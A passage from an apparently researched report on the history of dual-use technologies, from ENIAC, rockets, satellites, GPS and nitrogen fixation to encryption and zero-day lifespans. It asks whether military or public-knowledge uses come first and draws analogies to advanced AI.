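The calculation didn't settle the question. The physicists had to treat the problem in one dimension and leave out several effects, and even so they used 95% of the machine's control capacity. In May 1950 Teller was still complaining that Los Alamos was in a "state of phenomenal ignorance" about the Super. The hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in November 1952 had a different design that was easier to calculate, and nobody ran the full Super calculation until the late 1960s.

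ENIAC also did some pure mathematics early on. *Setting-up early computer programs* (Bullynck and De Mol, 2010) reconstructs a program by the number theorist D. H. Lehmer, who sat on a committee preparing for the Army's use of the machine. For a prime number p, the program looked for the smallest power of 2 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 7, that is the third power, 8. Thomas Haigh, a historian writing on the SIGCIS mailing list, found Lehmer in the machine's log in April and May 1946, about four months after the Los Alamos run began. Bullynck and De Mol put the bomb work after test programs like Lehmer's, but the log entry from December 1945 rules that out.

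The first computer weather forecasts came in 1950. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, describes how five meteorologists arrived at the Army's laboratory in Maryland on March 5 and worked for 33 days and nights with only brief breaks. They treated the atmosphere as a single sheet of air at the level where the pressure is 500 hectopascals, roughly halfway up by weight. Their equation can be written as

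d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

where ζ is the spin of a parcel of air relative to the ground and f is the spin it has because the Earth turns. The sum stays the same as the parcel moves. If air drifts north, where f is larger, its own spin has to fall, and this bends the flow into the large waves that carry weather around the globe.

The team began with a map of the observed height of the 500-hectopascal level at 304 points, mostly over North America and the surrounding oceans. They used the heights to work out the wind and the spin at each point. The machine then calculated how the wind would carry the spin, converted the result into a change in height at every point, and moved the map forward by a small step in time. It repeated this until it had covered 24 hours. One forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the team could just keep up with the weather as long as nothing broke down.

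The results were mixed. The team called its forecast for January 5, 1949 "uniformly poor". Lynch recomputed all four forecasts with modern data and compared them with the assumption that tomorrow's map would look like today's. The assumption did at least as well as the forecast in three of the four cases when measured by average error. But three of the forecasts did substantially better than the assumption at predicting the slopes in the map, which matter more to the weather. The results were good enough to persuade meteorologists, and computer forecasts were in regular use within about five years.

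Even this project had military backing. The US Navy funded it from 1946, as Lynch records, and the Army lent the machine. According to *The First Numerical Weather Prediction on ENIAC* (2011), part of the appeal was the hope of using weather control as a weapon.

The two large calculations are a test of whether ground truth decides which use comes first. Anyone could check a weather forecast against the next day's map, but checking the Super calculation required building a bomb. Los Alamos still got the machine more than four years earlier. Being easy to check may have helped computer forecasting improve once it began, but it did not get meteorologists access to the machine first.

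### Rockets and satellites

Germany began firing V-2 rockets at Paris and London on September 8, 1944. After the war, the US Army shipped captured V-2s to New Mexico, mainly to learn how to build and launch large rockets, and offered scientists space on them for instruments.

The offer came about partly by luck. According to a NASA history reproduced by American Spacecraft, the firing range was too narrow for long flights, so the Army had to shoot the missiles almost straight up. This made them ideal for studying the upper atmosphere, and physicists and astronomers met at the Naval Research Laboratory on January 16, 1946 to discuss what to send. Weapons and Warfare's *V-2 Rocket, White Sands, NM 1946/11/21* dates the first V-2 flight with scientific instruments to May 10, twenty months after the first attacks.

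That October a V-2 brought back the first record of the Sun's spectrum from above most of the atmosphere, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light. Two weeks later another took the first pictures of the Earth from space. Smithsonian Magazine's *First V2 Rocket Launch in America Was 75 Years Ago Today* reports that the Army fired more than 70 of the rockets by 1952, for both military and scientific purposes. A single flight often served both. The panel that oversaw the experiments wanted to learn about the upper atmosphere, the Sun's radiation and the V-2 itself, according to AIP's *Upper Atmosphere Rocket Research Panel (V-2 Panel) reports*.

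Satellites have the longest gap between the two uses. CORONA, the first American spy satellite program, recovered its first film on August 18, 1960. That mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. NASA launched the first Landsat, a civilian satellite for photographing the Earth's land surface, almost twelve years later, on July 23, 1972.

CORONA, however, was meant to find out what was true about the Soviet Union, which makes it an epistemic use rather than a weapon, though not a public one. According to the CIA, analysts used the photographs to estimate Soviet grain harvests as well as missile numbers, and the agency credits CORONA and its successors with making arms control agreements possible. The CIA's *CORONA* includes a 1971 appraisal of how useful the pictures would be for finding minerals, but the pictures stayed secret until 1995,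 so geologists outside the government couldn't use them before then. Secret knowledge came first here, as one would expect if the buyer mainly wants to keep the value of a discovery.

### Nitrogen fixation

Before the First World War, farmers and explosives makers both depended on nitrate from Chile. In 1909, Fritz Haber devised an apparatus that made ammonia from hydrogen and atmospheric nitrogen, using high pressure and a catalyst. Carl Bosch and others at the German chemical company BASF spent four years turning it into an industrial process, and BASF opened the first plant at Oppau in 1913. BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant* describes it as the crucial step toward making fertilizer industrially. According to Chateau Monty's *Haber Bosch*, the plant started at about 9,000 tons of ammonia a year, enough for 36,000 tons of the fertilizer ammonium sulfate.

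Ammonia can also be used to make explosives. A factory can burn it over a suitable catalyst and turn the resulting gases into nitric acid, which goes into TNT and most other modern explosives. By late 1914 the German army was short of ammunition, and the government gave ammonia the highest priority. Oppau began converting ammonia into nitric acid for the explosives industry, according to BASF's *1914*.

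Synthetic nitrogen was sold for fertilizer before it was used in explosives, but not by much. The plant had been open for less than a year when World War I began, and Travis (2015), in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*, concludes that the earliest large-scale application of the process was in explosives. So explosives arguably had the first major effect, though fertilizer mattered far more over the following century because it helps to feed billions of people. This case shows that a technology's first use doesn't have to be a weapon, but since fertilizer isn't a form of knowledge, it can't show that public knowledge often comes first.

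### The lags compared

The table gives the main dates. Where a technology has two well-known civil uses, both are included.

| Technology | First major military or secret use | Civil or public-knowledge use | Gap | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Bomb test, July 1945 | Isotopes for research, August 1946 | 1 year | US Army, then the AEC |
| Fission | Bomb test, July 1945 | Usable electricity, December 1951 | 6.4 years | US Army, then the AEC |
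| Computing | Hydrogen-bomb calculation, December 1945 | Number theory, April 1946 | 4 months | US Army for both |
| Computing | Hydrogen-bomb calculation, December 1945 | Weather forecasts, March 1950 | 4.2 years | US Army (machine), US Navy (weather project) |
| Rockets | V-2 attacks, September 1944 | Upper-atmosphere research, May 1946 | 1.7 years | German army, then US Army |
| Satellites | CORONA photographs, August 1960 | Landsat, July 1972 | 11.9 years | CIA and US Air Force, then NASA |
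| Nitrogen fixation | Explosives, from late 1914 | Fertilizer, September 1913 | Civil use first by 1 to 2 years | BASF, then also the German government |

The length of a gap depends heavily on which civil use is listed in the third column. For computing, the gap is over four years if the weather forecasts count as the first contribution to public knowledge, but only four months if Lehmer's number theory does. Lehmer's program was a test for an Army machine and few people noticed it, so the longer gap probably better reflects when the public began to benefit substantially.

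For satellites, the order depends on which public satellite is compared with the CORONA spy satellites. Landsat is the closer match, because it also photographed the ground in some detail, and by that comparison spying came first. But NASA's first weather satellite, TIROS-1, began sending back pictures of clouds in April 1960, four months before CORONA's first success. If any satellite that helped the public learn about the Earth counts, public use came first.

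Which use came first also depends on what we count as the start of the technology. If the first row covered artificial radioactivity instead of fission, public knowledge would come first by about a decade, because biologists were already using cyclotron isotopes in the 1930s.

### Why the famous cases mislead

People who argue that weapons come first tend to mention the atomic bomb because it is well known. They rarely mention a technology that hospitals used for thirty years before an army found a minor use for it. Choosing examples this way can suggest a strong pattern where none exists.

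Suppose there have been 100 dual-use technologies, and military use came first in only 30 of them. Suppose also that writers on the subject remember half of those 30, but only one in twenty of the other 70. They will then remember 15 cases in which military use came first and three or four in which it didn't. Military use would have come first in about 80% of the cases they remember, but in only 30% of all cases.

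These numbers are invented, but the table has the same problem. Military or secret use comes first in four of its five technologies, which is also 80%. The table includes nitrogen fixation because it is a well-known exception, so its inclusion is not evidence of how common exceptions are. A fair test would require finding the first use of every item on a list compiled for another purpose, such as all the major inventions in a given patent class. Without that, the cases can show how a military use comes first, but not how often it does.

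### War and rivalry

War explains much of the order in which the uses came. BASF's plant at Oppau comes closest to an experiment, because the process, the plant and the company stayed the same when war broke out. BASF made fertilizer there in peacetime, but within months the government wanted explosives.

The timing of fission's discovery was also unlucky. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, the rare form of uranium. Gosling explains that this made nuclear power look possible but not necessarily a bomb, because a bomb would need fast neutrons and nobody yet had enough uranium-235 to test their effect on it. On the physics alone, a power station may have looked closer than a bomb. If Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in 1928, engineers might have had several years to work on reactors before any government was frightened enough to spend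 $2 billion on a bomb.

However, the military use can come first even without a war. When ENIAC ran the Los Alamos problem, Japan had already surrendered and the Soviet Union was nearly four years from testing its own atomic bomb. CORONA was entirely a Cold War program. Rivalry between states seems to be enough, as the prisoner's dilemma would suggest, even if the rival's program is weak. Roosevelt was responding to a German bomb program that never came close to producing a weapon.

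Rivalry may determine what a government wants to do first, but wealth and safety also affect whether it can. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all had reasons to want an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and all of them did some research. Britain lacked the resources while it was fighting for survival, and Japan ran short of materials. Only the United States, which had money and was protected by an ocean on either side, finished a bomb before the war ended.

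### The same sponsor for both uses

Another explanation is that whoever owns an expensive machine decides what it does first. The Army owned the Oak Ridge reactor, ENIAC and the captured V-2s. It used each for its own purposes first, then let scientists use it, usually soon afterward. Physics Today's *From Mars to Minerva* describes how the AEC's laboratories later did much the same with computers, developing them for weapons and then applying them to many kinds of physical problems. On this view, the order depends more on the owner's priorities than on the nature of fission or computing. This would also explain why fertilizer came first at Oppau, since BASF owned the plant and sold to farmers.

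The sponsor's money also made the second use cheap, because the hospital that paid $367 for its carbon-14 did not have to pay for the reactor. The historian Angela Creager told Inside Science that radioisotopes would never have had such an impact without the war. Without the bomb, biologists might have had their isotopes later or in much smaller amounts, so the gap in the table can't be treated as a simple delay. How often military money has helped civilian research in this way, and how often it has crowded it out, is a separate question.

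The gaps are mostly consistent with this. Where the Army controlled both the machine and its first open use, scientists waited four to twenty months. The wait was almost twelve years where one agency had the spy satellites and another had to build its own for the public. But that is a single case, and the CIA could have shortened the wait by releasing its photographs, which it kept secret even after looking into using them to find minerals.

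Sharing may have been easier for the Army because it could more easily keep its secrets separate from what it gave away. A rival could learn very little about building a bomb from a flask of carbon-14, and nothing about the hydrogen bomb from a weather forecast. From a spy photograph, however, a rival could learn how sharp the camera is and where it has been pointed. A sponsor that has both uses can share the open one freely if doing so doesn't reveal the secret one.

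Advanced AI mostly passes this test. A model can forecast cholera for a charity without revealing any of the flaws it has found for an intelligence agency. Unlike ENIAC, which the US Army owned, the strongest models belong to private companies that sell access to millions of customers. These companies are more like BASF, which is a reason to expect commercial uses to come before either hacking or public knowledge. But a government might override commercial uses in a crisis. BASF had been selling its new fertilizer for little more than a year when the German government decided that it needed the ammonia for explosives.

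## What moved earlier technologies toward public knowledge or toward weapons?

Whoever owns an expensive technology usually decides how it is used first, but owners sometimes change their minds. The US government controlled the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites, the CORONA spy photographs, the Landsat images and a stock of biological weapons. Between 1969 and 2008 it gave up the weapons and opened the GPS signals and both sets of images to everyone. Some popular explanations for these decisions are much better supported than others.

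### Satellite positioning

A GPS satellite broadcasts the exact time and its own orbit. A receiver that picks up at least four satellites can work out where it is. The receiver doesn't transmit anything, so any number of people can use an open signal at once, which makes it a public good. The armed forces also have encrypted signals that only authorized users can read.

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The plane had drifted into Soviet airspace on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. Two weeks later the White House (1983) offered to let civilian aircraft use GPS once the system was operational, which it expected in 1988. Many histories treat this offer as the moment GPS changed from a military system to a civilian one.

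Weeden (2025), a former Air Force officer who studies space policy, finds little evidence that the disaster opened GPS to civilians. The Pentagon memo that set up the program in April 1973 already told its designers to consider civilian needs, and in 1981 the Pentagon announced a policy of civilian access. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* reports that the project plan of July 1974 included an unencrypted signal for both military and civilian users, and that civilians were using GPS before 1983. Weeden reports that there was no order in late 1983 to open the system, and that former officials can't recall any specific change that followed from the offer.

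Even so, the offer probably sped up the existing plans for civil aviation, and officials cited it for years whenever the armed forces and civilian agencies disagreed about GPS. The disaster seems to have turned a little-known plan into a public promise that was hard to withdraw.

The promise did not cover accuracy. The armed forces added a random error, called selective availability, to the open signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. Civilians soon found ways around the error. In differential GPS, a station at a known location compares its true position with the position GPS gives, then broadcasts the difference so that nearby receivers can subtract it. The Department of Transportation set up a program to broadcast corrections from satellites over the whole United States while the armed forces were still adding the error.

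After nearly a year of argument between agencies, a 1996 policy promised to end the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals within ten years, and it ended in May 2000, about six years early. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that civilian positions would become up to ten times more accurate and that, according to threat assessments, the change would do minimal harm to national security. The armed forces had also shown that they could block the signal in one region without degrading it everywhere. Commercial interest was growing too, and the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and an $8 billion market that was expected to double within three years.

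Some people doubted the official reasons. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected rumors that Clinton wanted to undercut the Europeans, to divide a radio conference in Istanbul, or to help Vice President Gore's presidential campaign. The European explanation has the most support. A few years earlier, the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* reported that Scott Pace of RAND had warned that users from Japan to Europe were reluctant to depend on GPS and might back a competitor unless Washington guaranteed access. According to Weeden, American officials hoped that a free and accurate signal would remove other countries' reason to build their own systems and leave everyone relying on one that the US military controlled. For the same reason, proposals to charge users made little progress.

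This failed as a way of keeping control. The European Union launched its Galileo program in 1999, and American attempts to talk it out of the project only strengthened European support. But the approach spread a public good extremely well. One study that Weeden cites roughly estimated the benefits to the United States alone at $1.4 trillion by 2017.

The government didn't have to care more about public knowledge than before to end the deliberate error. By 2000 the error did little against a capable enemy, who could correct for it too, and it made GPS less accurate for a growing number of civilians. The decision to end it then survived a war, unlike BASF's plan to make fertilizer at Oppau. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and at the start of the Iraq war, the government publicly reaffirmed that the civilian signal would stay available. In 2007 it decided to buy new satellites that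 can't add the error, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS site.

But the armed forces kept the ability to deny GPS to others. Weeden argues that their interest in jamming enemies gave them a reason not to strengthen civilian signals against attack. By 2024, interference with satellite navigation was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly near armed conflicts.

### Satellite images

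CORONA stopped taking photographs in 1972, and the CIA kept them secret for another 23 years. *Declassification's Great Leap Forward* (Ruffner, 1996) gives an insider's account of their release. In 1992, with the Cold War over, the CIA's director set up a task force to study releasing them. By early 1994 it had concluded that publishing the photographs posed no threat, because the cameras were long obsolete. Members of Congress and a government task force on the environment wanted the photographs released.

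The release still took another year. Officials worried about admitting that the United States had photographed friendly countries, and about accusations of domestic spying, since the satellites had photographed America as well. They were especially afraid that releasing old pictures would make it harder to refuse requests for newer ones. Then the lawyers advised that only the president could approve the release. Gore, who had long been interested in the environment, took up the matter and separated it from a slower, broader order on old secrets. Clinton signed the separate order in February 1995.

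The release included more than 800,000 images. Geographers can now compare a forest in a 1962 spy photograph with the same forest today, although the CIA didn't take the photograph for that purpose.

The order that released the CORONA satellite pictures failed to open a similar collection, so the end of the Cold War and the age of the cameras don't fully explain the release. The White House's *Executive Order 12951* (1995) required the pictures from CORONA and two related programs to be sent to the National Archives within 18 months. It also required the CIA's director to finish reviewing pictures from other obsolete film satellites within five years. These included HEXAGON, which had stopped operating in 1984. But intelligence agencies effectively ignored the review and Congress didn't press them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Imagery Set to be Disclosed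 in 2013* (2012). The government formally declared HEXAGON obsolete only in 2011, and by October 2012 it had released almost none of the pictures.

The wording of the order probably made a difference. For CORONA, it specified which pictures to release, who would receive them and when. For everything else, it required only a review and left the decisions to the head of the agency that was keeping the material secret.

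Landsat's pictures were never secret, but for a long time they were expensive. In the 1970s a photographic image cost $20. In 1984 the government handed operations to a private company, EOSAT, hoping to create a commercial market. *Opening the archive* (Wulder, Masek and colleagues, 2012) reports that the price of a scene then rose to as much as $4,400, copyright rules stopped buyers from sharing what they had bought, and the company collected less data and paid less attention to sensor quality. From 1986 to 1999, researchers published fewer than 400 papers a year that mentioned Landsat in the title, abstract or keywords.

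The US Geological Survey (USGS) took over Landsat in 1999, cut the price of an image to $600 and allowed sharing. In 2001, the best year for sales, it distributed about 25,000 images. It made the whole archive free online in 2008, and in 2010 it distributed about 2.5 million images, a hundred times as many as in 2001. By 2017, the number of Landsat papers had reached almost 1,600 a year, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*, by Zhu, Wulder and colleagues.

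Other things changed besides the price. Users no longer had to wait for tapes in the mail, the USGS began correcting the images for hills and valleys before releasing them, and computers had become better at handling thousands of images at once. Zhu and colleagues think the increase was too sharp for better internet connections to explain. A more careful study, *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, matched about 24,000 Landsat publications to the almost 3,000 places they studied. It found that lower prices and looser sharing rules substantially increased both the quantity and quality of the research.

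The figures also show why selling knowledge can waste most of its value. At $600 each, 25,000 images brought in at most $15 million a year. In a later survey cited by Zhu and colleagues, American users valued the 2.38 million free images they had downloaded at $1.8 billion, or about $756 each on average. If every image had been worth that much to its user, the USGS would probably have sold far more of them at $600. More likely, a few images were worth a lot and most were worth less than the price, or their users had no budget for them. Charging for the images prevented most of their uses and raised fairly little money.

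Free access to Landsat data is easier to reverse than accurate GPS. In 2018 the government was again studying the effects of charging a fee. *Satellite Remote Sensing of Alpine Vegetation Dynamics* points out that free satellite data depends on continued political commitment, not on a technical condition that can't be reversed.

### Giving up biological weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an American complex with a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site at Dugway in Utah. The Pentagon argued that it needed such weapons to match the Soviets, but Nixon overruled it in November 1969, as Time reported that week. The United States would stop developing and producing biological weapons,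 destroy its stocks, and limit its research to defense.

Nixon's statement left out toxins, the poisons that living things make. A second announcement added them in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the change to one man, the biologist Matthew Meselson, though members of Congress had also objected to the omission.

Nixon's reasons for renouncing biological weapons are still debated. Secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a large scale, according to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, so he is unlikely to have given them up because they didn't work. The review considers it more plausible that American planners feared poorer countries would adopt germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this view, the renunciation was meant to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons weren't worth the effort. The Vietnam War probably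 mattered too, because the government was being heavily criticized for spraying herbicides there and would benefit from showing restraint.

In 1972 governments signed a convention that banned the development and production of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and became one of the convention's three official custodians. Its leaders then secretly broke the convention and expanded their research, as David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand*.

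A small change to the earlier example of two rival states shows why one power might give up a weapon without inspections while another cheats. Suppose that each state gets 6 if both renounce germ weapons and 3 if both keep them. In the ordinary dilemma, a state that renounces alone gets only 1, so neither takes the risk. But a state with nuclear weapons can use them to deter a germ attack. Say that renouncing alone is worth 4 to the United States, partly because it discourages poorer countries from starting programs, and that keeping the weapons alone is worth 5. Then the United States does better to renounce whether the Soviet Union renounces (6 instead of 5) or keeps its weapons (4 instead of 3), so it can decide without inspections.

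The numbers are invented. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so the same logic should have applied there, but its leaders evidently valued germ weapons more highly. If they thought being the only power with germ weapons was worth 8, their best plan was to sign the convention and cheat, unless inspectors were likely to catch them. A weapon's military value is partly a matter of opinion, and the two governments reached opposite conclusions from much the same biology.

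Renunciation without verification therefore ended a large weapons program in the United States, which wanted to end it, and gave other governments a rule to cite. It didn't stop America's main rival, and it may have made a secret program more attractive by removing the American one. Its largest effect may have been on countries that never started a program, but there is no good way to count those.

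Inspections would have been difficult in any case. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine does much of the same early work as one that grows it for a bomb. The two differ mainly in what people do with the result. Buyers of a software flaw also differ mainly in how they use it.

### Does military research feed public knowledge or displace it?

Opening an archive only releases knowledge that somebody has already paid for. If armed forces fund research first, they may also change how much research others do. Military contracts could take scientists away from open work, which economists call crowding out, or create tools and skills that lead to more research elsewhere, which they call crowding in.

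It is hard to tell which happens, because governments don't choose what to fund at random. If a government pays for electronics research when electronics is booming, companies would have spent more on it anyway. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tried to avoid this problem using data on industries in rich countries and on individual French companies. They related private research spending to earlier government funding, but used only the part of the change in funding predicted by changes in defense research.

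Suppose aircraft makers usually receive 40% of a country's defense research money and textile makers 1%. A foreign crisis then leads the government to add $1 billion. The predicted increase is $400 million for aircraft and $10 million for textiles, and neither figure depends on how well those industries are doing that year. If private research later grows faster in aircraft than in textiles, and the same thing happens across many countries and years, the defense money is a likely cause.

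Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research in the same industry or company. In an industry where the government spends $1 billion and companies spend $4 billion, another $100 million of government money would lead companies to spend $200 million to $240 million more. Private research in the same industry also grew in other countries, and the extra private research that came from defense spending raised productivity.

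This is good evidence that defense research doesn't usually displace private research, but the companies may have kept the results to themselves. The growth abroad could mean that knowledge crossed borders, or just that foreign companies feared falling behind.

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, studied a single, much larger burst of military research. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed thousands of contracts with companies and universities and spent ten to a hundred times as much as the government had before. Gross and Sampat gathered data on every invention from these contracts and tracked later activity in the places and technologies that had received the money. They found that the contracts had started clusters of high-technology industry across the country, with more new companies and jobs. The effects lasted until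 at least the 1970s, long after the office had closed, apparently because each cluster kept attracting more inventive work.

The study measured innovation by counting patents, according to an ITIF summary. This makes it somewhat better evidence about public knowledge than spending figures, because a patent describes an invention for anyone to read. But a patent also lets its owner stop others from using the invention, and a count of patents leaves out wartime secrets and discoveries that scientists published without patenting. The Second World War was also an unusual case, and in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn that there are limits to generalizing from it.

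Gross and Sampat also found that the contracts permanently shifted American innovation toward the technologies the office had funded. A country can therefore do more research in total while giving some subjects a smaller share of it. The historian Naomi Oreskes found something similar in ocean research.

After the Second World War, the US Navy became the main funder of American marine research. To hide its own submarines and find the enemy's, it needed to know the shape of the seafloor and how sound travels through water. In *Science on a Mission*, Oreskes (2020) uses detailed case studies to describe how the Navy's money transformed scientists' understanding of deep ocean circulation and helped to establish plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large moving pieces. Plate tectonics was a major addition to public knowledge of the planet.

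Life in the sea got much less attention. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a Navy-funded research submersible, to look for giant squid. Studying sea life wasn't a top priority for the Navy, and the first glimpses of the animals came decades later than they might have, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. In a German review of the book, Thomas Weber writes that scientists now understand very well how sound travels through the ocean but still disagree about how to count fish.

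Oreskes's findings don't contradict those of the economists, because Moretti and colleagues measured how much research took place, while Oreskes examined what it was about. The total amount of research doesn't reveal which questions went unasked, and it's hard to tell from case studies what would have happened without the Navy. Perhaps some other agency would have paid to look for squid. Or perhaps nobody would have paid for Alvin, and scientists would have missed the squid and learned less about the seafloor.

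Whether military funding displaces other research depends largely on whether people and equipment are in short supply. Suppose ocean scientists have 40 days of ship time a year and spend half of them on biology. The Navy then pays for 60 more days to map the seafloor. If there are enough ships and scientists, biology still gets its 20 days, though its share of the total falls from a half to a fifth. If only 50 days of ship time exist at any price, the Navy can't get all 60 of its days, and biology may lose some of its own. Over several years a country can build more ships and train more scientists, so displacement is likely to be worst early on. The same may be true of computing power for AI, which also takes years to expand.

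### The causes that recur

Five causes come up repeatedly in these cases, and each of them has also failed to have the expected effect.

- The end of a war or a rivalry can remove the reason for a secret. The CIA released the CORONA photographs after the Cold War. But HEXAGON's stayed secret for two more decades, and ENIAC began its hydrogen-bomb calculation after Japan had surrendered.
- Falling cost can make it practical to give knowledge away, as the internet did for Landsat images. Low cost can also spread weapons, which is why American planners worried about poor countries with germs.
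- A civilian market creates people with a reason to demand access. Millions of users helped to end the deliberate error in GPS. When the government tried to create a market for Landsat images in 1984, however, the seller's high prices kept most of the public out.
- A rule of release can overcome an agency's habit of secrecy if it says what to publish and by when. The 1995 order did this for CORONA. Its vaguer demand for a review of other systems led to almost nothing for more than fifteen years.
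- Low military value makes a capability cheap to give up or to share. This helps to explain the American renunciation of biological weapons and the end of the GPS error, which civilians had already learned to correct. It failed with the Soviet Union, whose leaders did not agree that germ weapons were worth so little.

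## How was computer security work divided between attack and public protection before AI?

Computer security is the closest precedent for AI that can hack, because attackers and defenders have much the same skills and often produce the same thing. By contrast, a nuclear reactor's military and civilian products, such as plutonium for bombs and carbon-14 for hospitals, are easy to tell apart. Encryption went from a near-monopoly of intelligence agencies to a free public tool in about 25 years. People still buy and sell software flaws in secret, but much of the automated search for them became a public service.

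### How encryption became public

For most of the twentieth century, the agencies that broke foreign codes also employed most of the people who could design good ones. These agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ in Britain. Outsiders had little to read about codes and few reasons to study them until banks began sending money by computer.

Encryption was also hard to use widely because two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Armies could afford couriers, but the expense made this impractical for a shop with a million customers. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent.

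Suppose Anne and Ben openly agree to use the numbers 3 and 17. Anne secretly picks 4, raises 3 to that power, divides by 17 and sends Ben the remainder, 13. Ben secretly picks 7, does the same and sends 11. Anne then raises Ben's 11 to the power of 4, Ben raises Anne's 13 to the power of 7, and each divides by 17. Both get a remainder of 4, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 13 and 11, but needs one of the secret powers to get the key. Anyone can find those by trial and error when the numbers are this small. When they are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a way for an ordinary computer to do it in a reasonable time.

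GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography in secret before outside researchers published it. James Ellis, who worked for the agency, argued in 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible, and two colleagues had worked out practical methods by 1974. The agency apparently made little use of them and didn't reveal them until 1997. The public discovery came up to six years after the secret one but had a far larger effect.

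Publication of encryption research was hard to undo. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineering society that had published Diffie and Hellman's work that such papers might violate arms export rules. Researchers kept publishing, and programmers in any country could then use the mathematics to write the software, so American export rules mostly restricted American companies.

Those rules treated strong encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s, companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers, to break a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape web browser. The version Netscape could sell in the United States used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶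 times as many possible values.

The courts made the export rules on encryption harder to defend but never finally overturned them. The government had ruled that an American could export a printed book of encryption programs but not a disk of the same programs. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued in 1995, arguing that source code was speech. A district court agreed, and so did an appeals court panel in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

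Online commerce probably had more influence on the export rules. Shoppers needed strong encryption to send their card numbers safely, and American software companies complained that export limits would drive foreign customers to foreign competitors. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave a copy of each key with the authorities. Few people wanted one, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could defeat the government's access while keeping the encryption. New rules in January 2000 let companies export most strong encryption products after a review, and let programmers post encryption source code online. The United States still requires reviews or reports for some encryption exports.

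As with GPS, the government dropped a restriction once it was hurting a growing market and doing little to stop a capable enemy. But wide use of encryption gave governments a new reason to hack. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, notes that they have increasingly turned to hacking tools when encryption keeps them out of a suspect's phone. A spy who can't read a message in transit can still read it on the phone if the phone's software has a flaw to exploit.

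### How long a flaw stays secret

Someone who finds a zero-day can use it, sell it, report it to the software's makers or publish it. Keeping it secret makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it soon. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, measured how likely others were to find the same zero-day, using records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a company that sells zero-days to governments and other customers, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*.

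The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after somebody first found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

The flaws died faster than outsiders rediscovered them. If they died at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years means about 13% died in the first year, more than twice the 5.7% that outsiders disclosed. Some of the flaws that outsiders didn't disclose died by accident, when programmers rewrote the code without knowing it contained a flaw. Ablon and Bogart call such a flaw a zombie, because attackers can still use it against older versions.

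Anyone who kept a flaw secret therefore expected to lose little from the risk that someone else would find it. In the earlier worked example, a 10% monthly chance of rediscovery nearly halved the expected return on an exploit. At 5.7% a year, the monthly chance is about 0.5%, and the return falls by only about 3%.

Turning a known flaw into a working exploit was fairly quick, with a median time of 22 days, though one exploit took 955.

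The average of 6.9 years is uncertain because more than half the flaws were still secret when the study ended, and Ablon and Bogart had to estimate how long those would last. They give a range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Exploits the company bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people knew about them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection is small and may be unusual. It adds that the study measured how often flaws become public, while critics of secrecy mainly worry about foreign agencies finding the same flaws and keeping them secret too.

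A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, found that flaws stayed usable for less time than the earlier study had found. Flaws in companies' core systems, such as mail servers, lasted an average of 1,115 days, or about three years, and those in most other categories lasted less time. The two findings are compatible because the later study used public records, which leave out flaws that are still secret. The later study also estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for the Marine Corps would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. That is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year if the Corps keeps exactly five, so an arsenal can be expensive even when a single flaw is cheap to keep.

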